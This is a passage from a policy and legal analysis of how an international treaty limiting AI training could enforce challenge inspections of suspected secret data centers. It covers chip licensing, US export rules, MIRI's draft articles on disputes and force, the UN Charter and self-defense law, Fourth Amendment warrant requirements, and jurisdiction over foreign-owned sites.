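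Making permission to operate depend on inspection could have a much larger effect. Scher and colleagues mention that American meat plants may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. An owner who turns an inspector away can't slaughter that day. In the earlier example, state B had imported 100,000 chips and declared 90,000. If B could run its declared chips only while it admitted inspectors everywhere, keeping them out of the warehouse would idle nine times as much computing power as the warehouse contains.

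The members would need a way to enforce the stoppage, such as chips that stop working unless several governments renew their license. A seven-day license would interrupt a month-long run on 1,000 chips, but 10,000 chips could finish two runs of that size before it expired. The hidden chips in the warehouse would probably have no such lock, or a broken one, so the members would have to pressure B by letting the licenses at its declared sites lapse. Hospitals and companies that had done nothing wrong would then lose their computing too, and B might bet that other governments would not go through with it.

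Scher and colleagues describe further options of this kind but leave them out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chip clusters, or they could put important data centers in third countries that could seize them. They propose these measures for use against a state that leaves the agreement, but the same measures could be used against one that refuses an inspection. Neither military is likely to accept a switch that its rival controls, especially one that a hacker might gain access to first.

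Under reciprocal suspension, a government could refuse one inspection for each one the other side refuses. This needs no new technology and leaves the rest of the treaty in force. The United States and China both want to see into each other's data centers, so each has something to lose. The drawback is that inspections stop entirely after a few rounds, which helps a government that is cheating more than one that is complying.

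B may also have a real reason to keep inspectors out and want to prove its innocence another way. The best offers are ones that a cheating government would be unwilling to make. Receipts from a furniture wholesaler are weak evidence because they are easy to forge. If B agreed to cut the building's power for a month and let satellites confirm that it had gone cold, any training run inside would stop. This would not reveal what the chips did earlier, but it would give the two sides time to negotiate. B could also move the servers under seal to a declared site, or admit a team from a country it trusts.

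### The American chip rule of November 2026

The United States already uses chip supply to obtain information about foreign data centers. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, covers data centers anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and certain other places. Suppliers who know their advanced chips will go to such a site need an American license. The threshold is the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the warehouse were in Malaysia and all its chips were rented to a Chinese company, its computing power would be 13 times the threshold.

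The rule also applies to chips that have already left the supplier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that if a data center starts serving such customers later, its operator needs a license even if it had no part in the original sale. Operators that were already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Threats under a treaty would also have to apply to governments as well as companies.

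According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), if a data center declines to give enough information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows a license is necessary, even though nobody has proved who the customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a weaker version, in which a refusal to answer is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping. Treaty drafters would face the same choice between letting a refusal cut off B's chips automatically and letting B restore its supply by clearing up the doubt in some other way.

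The rule does not require anyone to admit treaty inspectors, but Washington could add that condition to its licenses, which already carry others. Since January 2026, Washington has considered sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, provided that a third party tests the chips in the United States and the seller checks the customers and guards against remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

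The rule can't reach a site in China that runs on Huawei chips, or on American chips that smugglers have already delivered. It also puts no pressure on American data centers, which don't need an export license to buy chips at home. A Chinese company can also stay just below the threshold. With 750 H100s at the efficiency assumed earlier, it could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days, and it could rent from several unconnected data centers at once.

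A supplier can threaten to withhold only what it is still willing to sell. Years of export controls have left the United States with less to withhold from China, while a country such as Malaysia, which still buys large numbers of American chips, has much more to lose. On this reasoning, allowing H200 sales gave the United States some leverage that a complete ban would have removed.

China also has leverage. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that advanced industries need, and could restrict their export again if talks with Washington fail, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* expect Beijing to answer further American restrictions with restrictions of its own. If China demanded entry to a site in Texas, threatening to withhold rare earths would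 be more useful than threatening to withhold chips.

Allies make a cutoff more effective. In mid-November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea but not Taiwan, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). They promised to cooperate against theft and smuggling but did not commit to demanding inspections.

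American courts may also limit the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export regulations, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. If a court decided that the department needed such a law, much of the leverage over rented computing would disappear.

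### MIRI's Articles XI and XII

Article XI of MIRI's November draft covers disputes, and Article XII covers force. Under Article XI, state A tells state B about its concern and informs the Executive Council. B must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the chemical treaty allows. Scher and colleagues concede that even five days may be too long. If B took all five days and then another 24 hours to admit inspectors, the warehouse could complete two banned runs, even if the council decided instantly. A can save time by requesting a challenge inspection at once.

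If the council finds a violation, it can call for sanctions, impose extra monitoring or make B give up AI hardware. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks that sabotage AI development to seizing chips and bombing data centers.

Article XII lets any member take such actions without the council's approval if there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is working toward superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the rules on training, chips or research. Refusing inspectors is not one of those violations, because inspections come under a different article. B's refusal can add to A's evidence, but A could not bomb the warehouse for that reason alone.

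Under the article, members should try trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before using force, except in emergencies. Force must be necessary and proportionate, and must not serve as a pretext for regime change or taking territory. The attacker must publish what it is targeting and what would make it stop. In return, the other members promise not to retaliate or treat the action as a provocation. The council reviews each case afterwards.

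The consensus rule weakens these restraints where they matter most, between the two strongest members, because either can block nearly every collective step and still act alone. If B is China, it can block a finding against itself and therefore any joint call for sanctions. The United States could still impose its own sanctions and, if they failed, attack under Article XII. It could then block a finding that the attack was unjustified.

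Scher and colleagues defend putting the threat in writing. They argue that governments that understood the danger of superintelligence would use force against a rogue project whatever the treaty said, and that most agreements leave this unstated. If the threat is explicit, a potential cheat knows what to expect, and negotiators can limit who may attack, for what reason and for how long. Above all, they want the threat to deter a government that does not share their fears. A leader who sees superintelligence as a great prize will not stop because others call it dangerous, but might stop if the data center is likely to be destroyed.

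An explicit threat of force is more credible against small states than large ones. A government with one hidden site and no nuclear weapons has reason to believe the threat, but China or the United States would have reason to doubt it, since carrying it out could start a war with a nuclear power. Explicit wording would also be politically difficult. The US Senate would have to approve a text that allows China, in some circumstances, to bomb a data center in Texas, and Chinese leaders would have to accept that the United States could do the same in China.

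Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer virus, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Both show that governments do attack programs they fear. Neither had Security Council authorization, so they are little help in judging whether such attacks are lawful.

### The Charter's ban on force

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, with two accepted exceptions. The Security Council may authorize force, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII of MIRI's draft relies on the self-defense exception and adds that the speed and scale of the threat may require states to act before superintelligence exists.

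Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may use force in self-defense before it is attacked if an attack is imminent. The usual test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defense had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Others read Article 51 of the UN Charter literally and reject any right to use force before an attack occurs.

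Striking at a danger that is still developing has much less support. When Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack. In 2004, an expert panel appointed by the UN secretary-general concluded that states should bring non-imminent threats to the Security Council. A year later, the International Court held that Article 51 does not let a state use force merely to protect what it sees as its security interests. The United States has argued since 2002 that weapons of mass destruction justify a broader definition of imminence, but most governments have not accepted that.

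Using force against the warehouse would fail the *Caroline* test. Training a model is not an armed attack, and B may have no wish to harm anyone. A run at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would use only about a quarter of the computation behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone has been able to download since January 2025. Better algorithms would make the new model more capable, but A could hardly call one such run an imminent catastrophe. A much larger project on the verge of superintelligence would be a harder case. If MIRI is right about the danger, the harm could exceed that of any armed attack, and no one could prevent it by the time the threat became obvious. The law of self-defense is unsettled on threats of that kind.

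State A might instead send soldiers to open the gate without destroying anything. The Corfu Channel case is also a discouraging precedent for this. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept Albanian waters without permission and collected mines to use as evidence. The International Court rejected Britain's claim to a right to intervene to secure proof, and found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty.

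MIRI's drafters could reply that B agreed to all this when it joined. Advance consent has some precedent. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. But Article XII would give that power to a single rival government rather than to an organization. B would probably withdraw its consent before an attack, and lawyers disagree about whether it could do so. The UN Charter also prevails over any other treaty that conflicts with it. An explicit Security Council authorization would remove the legal doubt, but any permanent member could veto it.

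### Striking the wrong building

In August 1998 the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, with cruise missiles. It said the plant was linked to Osama bin Laden and to production of the nerve agent VX. The chemical evidence rested largely on one soil sample, and later investigations cast serious doubt on it. Sudan asked for a UN inquiry, which the United States opposed. Like the warehouse, the factory had an ordinary civilian use, and its attackers could not see inside.

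A refusal would make a state more tempted to attack a country that might be innocent. In the worked example, a state that attacked whenever the chance of cheating reached 67 percent would hit an innocent country one time in three, and a state that attacked at 25 percent would do so three times in four.

Sudan could not retaliate, but a nuclear power could, and it might do so whether or not it had been cheating. Suppose an attack on B would certainly stop any training run but carried a 5 percent risk of nuclear war. At a 67 percent chance of cheating, the attack would reduce the overall danger only if a completed run was likely enough to cause a disaster as bad as nuclear war:

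0.05 / 0.67 ≈ 7.5 percent

At a 25 percent chance of cheating, the figure rises to 20 percent. MIRI's team considers misaligned superintelligence worse than nuclear war and would accept a lower figure for a project close to building one. Someone who thinks that danger is remote would almost never accept the risk of an attack. They disagree about how dangerous the AI would be, and better inspection rules would not resolve that.

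The 5 percent is a guess. Limited attacks between nuclear powers have so far stayed limited. India and Pakistan, for example, exchanged air strikes in 2019 and May 2025 and stopped within days both times. But a large data center may also run a country's military networks, so an attack on it could look like an attempt to blind the armed forces before a larger assault.

Washington and Beijing would have little time to correct such a misunderstanding. According to VOA, they had no working alert system for AI incidents by mid-November 2026 and had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Chinese commanders who saw American missiles approaching would have minutes to decide whether the strike was aimed at one training run or was the start of a war. The attacker's explanation might not reach them in time, since Article XII allows the attacker to delay it until "security permits".

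## Which laws would open a private or foreign-owned site?

Treaties bind governments, but companies own most AI data centers. A government that has agreed to a challenge inspection of a private building therefore needs power under its own law to bring inspectors in against the owner's wishes. Without that power, it can break the agreement even while trying to comply. The United States is the best case to study because Congress has already written rules for challenge inspections of private property under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

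### A locked warehouse in Seattle

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. A judge may issue a search warrant only on "probable cause", and the warrant must describe the place and what the officials are looking for. This protection covers businesses too. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked commercial warehouse without a warrant. A treaty can't remove this protection, because American courts put the Constitution above international agreements.

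What officials must show depends on the kind of warrant. For an administrative warrant, they must show that they chose the site under reasonable general rules, such as a schedule or a random draw, but they don't need to suspect the owner of anything. For a criminal search warrant, they need evidence pointing to a crime at that particular place. Officials can sometimes inspect a few closely regulated kinds of business without a warrant. In 2015 the Supreme Court counted only four (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards) and declined to add hotels, so data centers would probably have trouble qualifying.

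Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention emphasized the Fourth Amendment. The Heritage Foundation warned in *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* that inspectors would demand an exhaustive look at companies' plants, files and databases. Senators Trent Lott and Jesse Helms obtained a compromise requiring a criminal search warrant for challenge inspections without the owner's consent. President Clinton certified that the government would follow this rule (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1997).

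Hersey and Ventura (1998) criticized the compromise in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*. They predicted that the Justice Department would usually be unable to meet the constitutional standard, which would make the inspections impractical. They also objected to a clause in a 1997 bill that would have stopped judges from blocking unconstitutional inspections. Their prediction remains untested because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

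### Warrants under the 1998 act

Congress put the compromise into the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, now part of Title 22 of the U.S. Code. The government must first ask the owner, or whoever is in charge of the premises, for consent. That person may refuse "for any reason or no reason". The government can then go to a judge, who normally hears only the government's side. Anyone who willfully blocks a legally authorized inspection is breaking the law.

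For a routine inspection, the judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant if the government swears to a list of facts, such as that the plant has to report its chemicals and that the treaty organization selected it properly. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, for which the government must give the judge appropriate evidence from the requesting state and any other evidence that someone has violated the act. Inspectors therefore have a harder time getting into a suspected secret site than into a plant that its owner has declared.

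The treaty and the act can also lead to different results. Suppose the warehouse is in Texas, and state A knows about it from a phone call it intercepted and will not reveal. A instead submits a satellite photograph of large cooling units. Under the chemical treaty's rules, the inspection would go ahead unless three-quarters of the council objected. But an American judge who saw only the photograph might refuse the warrant.

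It is hard to say how much evidence would be enough. The Supreme Court has refused to express probable cause as a percentage, and it doesn't require the suspicion to be more likely right than wrong. In 2003 it upheld the arrest of one of three men in a car that contained cocaine, although the police could not tell whose it was. A one-in-six chance, like that of each building left on state A's list in the earlier example, might not be enough.

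A criminal search warrant also requires a suspected crime. Owning 10,000 H100s is legal in the United States, so even perfect proof that they are in the warehouse would not justify a warrant today. Congress would first have to make it a crime to keep that many chips undeclared, as it did for possessing chemical weapons in 1998. Shipping records might then establish probable cause, but evidence of a banned training run would probably have to come from someone inside.

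Congress could also try to avoid the criminal standard. It could require every building with more than, say, 5 megawatts of computing equipment to register, and let officials check large industrial buildings under neutral rules with administrative warrants. Hersey and Ventura argue that such warrants do not suit challenge inspections, and a court might well agree if officials used one to search a single suspect's building. A program that visited every building of a certain type would be easier to defend in court, but it would be slow.

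Several smaller rules in the act would cause trouble if Congress copied them for AI:

| Rule in the 1998 act | Effect on an AI inspection |
|---|---|
| The owner's notice must include appropriate evidence or reasons from the requesting state | The owner could work out who had talked |
| Inspectors may not see research or personnel data unless the treaty requires it | Training logs and staff lists could be off limits |
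| No laboratory outside the United States may analyze samples | A similar rule for data would stop inspectors from taking logs abroad |
| The president may reject an inspector as a risk to the country's "economic well-being", and no court can review the decision | Engineers with experience at foreign AI companies would be easy to reject |
| An FBI agent accompanies each team, except at chemical weapons destruction plants | Staff might be afraid to speak freely |

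The first two rules allow for a better treaty. The word "appropriate" gives officials some discretion over what the owner sees, and an AI treaty could state that inspectors need training logs.

Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, if the IAEA can't get access to a location it has named, the Commerce Department may ask a neighbor to allow a visit instead. This can work for nuclear inspections because uranium particles may drift onto the neighbor's property. At a suspected AI training site, a neighbor's parking lot would be a good place for a heat camera, but inspectors couldn't count the chips from there.

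### The president's power to refuse

Even if the owner agrees or a judge signs the warrant, section 6727 of the act lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility, private or government, if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The word "may" means that a possible threat is enough. The section doesn't require the president to give reasons to the treaty organization or to offer the inspectors another way to resolve the suspicion. It also covers American bases abroad, because the U.S. Code defines the United States to include all places under its jurisdiction or control.

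The treaty contains no such exemption. Under Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, each member "shall permit" a challenge inspection. A sentence in Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced in FAS's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, lets a state take measures necessary to protect national security as part of managed access, such as covering a machine or restricting a room. A government lawyer could cite that sentence to refuse an inspection, but it does not let a state cancel the visit.

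A judge's refusal to issue a warrant is easier to defend than a president's decision to cancel the whole inspection. If a judge refused, the United States would still have to answer the suspicion by other means, but it could cite Part X, which allows for constitutional limits on searches. A president's cancellation would breach the treaty even though US law allows it, because a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse a breach.

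In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, Tucker called this the most damaging of three exemptions that the United States gave itself. The other two bar samples from leaving the country and limit how many American plants must make declarations and accept routine inspections. The exemption Tucker criticized most could do harm even if no president used it. In 2001, he reported that India and Russia had taken steps toward similar exemptions, and he warned that if Iran one day used the same excuse to keep inspectors out, the United States would be in a weak position to complain.

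The Clinton administration accepted the exemptions mainly for political reasons. According to Tucker, they were part of a deal with Senate leaders to secure ratification. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, so it would have failed if eight supporters had changed sides. The senators were much keener on inspecting other countries, and in their resolution they told the president to seek a challenge inspection urgently if another member's violation threatened American security.

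The exemption can also be defended on its merits. Some sites hold secrets, such as the design of a nuclear warhead, that no president would risk showing to foreigners, and governments have used inspections for spying, as they did in Iraq. If a president would refuse anyway, it may be better to acknowledge that in the law. But the section is far broader than this argument requires. A president could use it to protect an ordinary company's data center because its models might someday matter to the armed forces, which is true of almost any large AI data center.

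If the United States wrote the same clause into an AI law, China would probably want one too. Each could then block any inspection on its own territory, even under a treaty whose council gave neither a veto. Tucker suggested that President Bush promise not to use the exemption while in office, which would have let the United States request an inspection without giving other countries the same excuse to refuse. A narrower clause would last longer than one president's promise. It could cover only parts of a site and require the government to give written reasons and offer a substitute within hours, such as a power measurement and a chip count from the doorway.

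### What current AI laws allow

None of the main AI laws or bills was written for a challenge inspection. They regulate companies that the authorities already know about, and most rely on documents.

| Law or bill | What it gives the authorities | Entry to an undeclared site? | Could foreign or international inspectors use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Information from model providers; evaluations of their models | No power to search premises for a secret training run | No, though the Commission can appoint outside experts to work for it |
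| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protections | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 | No | No |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft in Congress) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Not by itself, since the evaluators work at known companies | No, the evaluators would represent the US government |

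The EU has the strongest powers now in force. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the documents are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, through a software interface or by examining the source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the power to evaluate a model does not extend to inspecting buildings, and the act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. National authorities can enter business premises to check AI products on sale, but this would not help much with a secret model that isn't on the market.

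Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can enter the premises of very large online platforms and ask staff to explain their algorithms. The EU could give the Commission a similar power over data centers, but it would need a separate rule to let a treaty's inspectors accompany Commission officials.

SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. The warehouse would need:

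10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^18 FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

The site's operator could therefore complete about a hundred of the runs banned in MIRI's November draft before the California law applied to it. The law's whistleblower protections could still help reveal a hidden site, but only if the whistleblower's employer is a developer the law covers.

Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor might notice that a company had bought more chips than its listed data centers could hold, but would have no power to search someone else's warehouse for the missing chips.

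The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a permanent inspectorate. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the bill has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Evaluators who worked inside a company every day would learn far more about its training runs than visitors who came on a day's notice. Congress could later let them share findings with a treaty organization, but China would have to trust American officials' reports about American companies. An international inspector working alongside them would be more convincing, but none of these laws provides for one.

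### China's stronger powers and closed door

Chinese law gives the authorities more power over companies than American law does, and it gives foreigners less power. Under rules from 2023, regulators can inspect generative AI services offered to the public, and the provider must explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. Chinese police authorize their own searches, whereas American police normally need a judge's approval. A Chinese company would have little chance of keeping out inspectors the country's leaders wanted to admit.

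China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in the country to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official permission. It isn't clear whether the law would treat a treaty inspectorate as such an agency, but few companies would hand over server logs until they knew. China has accepted hundreds of routine chemical inspections, so its government can make arrangements for foreign inspectors when it chooses, but it has not published rules for admitting them to data centers.

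The two systems could make each government distrust the other's explanations. In China a refusal would almost certainly be a political decision, while in the United States officials might sincerely want an inspection and lose in court. But because the judge normally hears only the government, officials who did not want the inspection could present a weak case and then blame the judge. An AI treaty could reduce this distrust by letting the requesting state send its evidence directly to the court, or by requiring the government to show the treaty's staff what it had filed.

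### An American building in Malaysia with a Chinese customer

Ownership across borders makes the question harder. Suppose the warehouse is in Malaysia (state C), and a company from the United States (state B) owns and operates it. A customer in China (state D) rents all 10,000 chips over the internet. State A suspects the customer of carrying out a banned training run and wants an inspection.

A has to direct its request to Malaysia. The chemical treaty lets a member request an inspection of any place under another member's "jurisdiction or control". According to the analysis on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, this means legal or physical control over what happens in a place. It covers a state's own territory, ships and aircraft registered there, its military bases abroad and any territory it occupies.

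The negotiators applied the phrase to places because they could not agree on how to apply it to companies. For example, they disagreed on whether a state "controls" a chemical agent made in another country by a company the state partly owns. They could agree more easily on who controlled the land under the factory. Malaysia controls the land under the warehouse, whatever the nationality of the owner or the customer.

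| Who | What they control | Who can compel them |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's government | The border, the police and the power supply | No one |
| The American operator | The doors, servers, customer accounts and usage records | Malaysia, and to some extent the United States |
| The Chinese customer | The program, the training data and copies of the model | Mainly China |

If Malaysia has joined the treaty and has a suitable search law, it can bring inspectors in without asking the US or Chinese government. If the treaty bans undeclared chips, counting the chips is enough to establish a violation, and Malaysia is responsible for it even though no Malaysian company is involved. Under MIRI's drafts, the visit would count toward Malaysia's quota of 20 inspections a year. A country that hosts many foreign data centers could use up its quota on other countries' projects.

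Finding out what the chips were doing requires more people to cooperate. The operator should know who rented them, for how long, and how much data went in and out. It may not know what the customer ran, especially if the customer encrypted the work. A customer in Shanghai can delete the program remotely before inspectors reach the site in Malaysia. Malaysia has no practical way to stop that, so an AI treaty would need to require China to make its companies preserve their records as soon as an inspection begins. The treaty could also require operators to save a customer's files before telling the customer about the inspection.

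The United States can help through the operator. International law generally lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, but not use its police there. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Washington could order the company to give inspectors its records or to cut off the customer, but it could not send the FBI to open the warehouse without Malaysia's permission.

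### When the host has not joined

If Malaysia had not joined the treaty, A would have no right to inspect the warehouse. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. Otherwise, any group of governments could agree among themselves to inspect a neighbor. Malaysia could still allow a single visit, and a Security Council order could oblige it to do so.

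The nuclear test-ban treaty has rules for sites that one state controls in another's territory. FAS's *On-Site Inspections*, a US government commentary on the treaty's inspection rules, describes three arrangements. If a member controls a site in another member's territory, the controlling state has the duties of the inspected state, and the host must help the inspectors get there. If the host is not a member, the controlling state must take "all necessary measures" to secure access and, if it fails, show that it took them. If an outside state controls a site in a member's territory, the member must do the same.

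These rules were mainly for military bases. According to FAS, the negotiators generally understood the second rule not to apply to sites owned by private companies, even companies incorporated in a member state. Malaysia would therefore not have to open the American-owned warehouse because it had not joined, and the United States would not have to open it under the second rule because the site was private.

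That gap matters little for nuclear tests, which companies don't carry out, but it would encourage AI companies to build data centers in countries outside the treaty. Drafters could close part of the gap by making each member responsible for large data centers that its companies own or operate anywhere. The United States would then have to order the operator to declare the warehouse, keep records and, if Malaysia allowed it, admit inspectors. If Malaysia refused, the United States could make the operator stop serving the customer or close the site. The treaty still wouldn't cover companies from other countries outside it.

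### How much computing the United States could reach

A rule for operators would mostly affect American companies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total, using public information. It uses each project's investment value as a rough measure of its computing capacity.

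| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of value among AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies, including inside China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Companies from the host country, other than China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Known operators included American but not Chinese companies in 26 countries, Chinese but not American companies in eight, such as Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh, and both in five. A treaty between just the United States and China could therefore reach data centers in many countries that had not joined, but mostly through American companies.

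Richardson and colleagues estimate how much of the world's computing the United States might have some legal claim over. They start with the 54 percent that another research group places on American soil, then add the American-operated share of the rest:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 76 percent

The figure is probably too high for a treaty on AI training. The 54 percent comes from a survey of hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that cloud companies run, and the 48 percent includes projects that nobody has built yet. The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024 and miss much of what has been built in China, where a gap matters most. A legal claim also doesn't guarantee control, because the host country may have its own claim and the operator may face contradictory orders from two governments.

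The data are least informative about sites that someone wants to hide. More than a third of the investment value is in projects with no known operator. Most of those projects are probably ordinary ones that had not announced a partner, but a state planning secret training would also avoid an American operator. American companies could help inspectors with the warehouse in Malaysia, whose owner is known, but not with one that belonged to a shell company and ran on smuggled chips.

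### Military and intelligence sites

Secrecy, rather than the Fourth Amendment, is the obstacle at a government's own data center, since the government can consent to a search of its own building. The chemical treaty covers military sites like any others, but the president's exemption fits them especially well. The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

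If the United States put the 10,000 chips on one of its bases in Germany, A would ask Washington, which controls the base, for an inspection, and Germany would have to help the inspectors reach the gate. If Germany had joined but the United States had not, Germany would have to ask for American permission, and its existing agreements about the base could limit what it could demand.

Governments also rent computing from companies, so a commercial building may contain military work. In 2022, for example, the Pentagon gave cloud contracts to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. If one classified room exempted the whole site, a government could shield a banned training run from inspection by renting a room in the same building for classified work. The exemption should therefore cover only the room, and the government should still have to account for the power and chips inside it.
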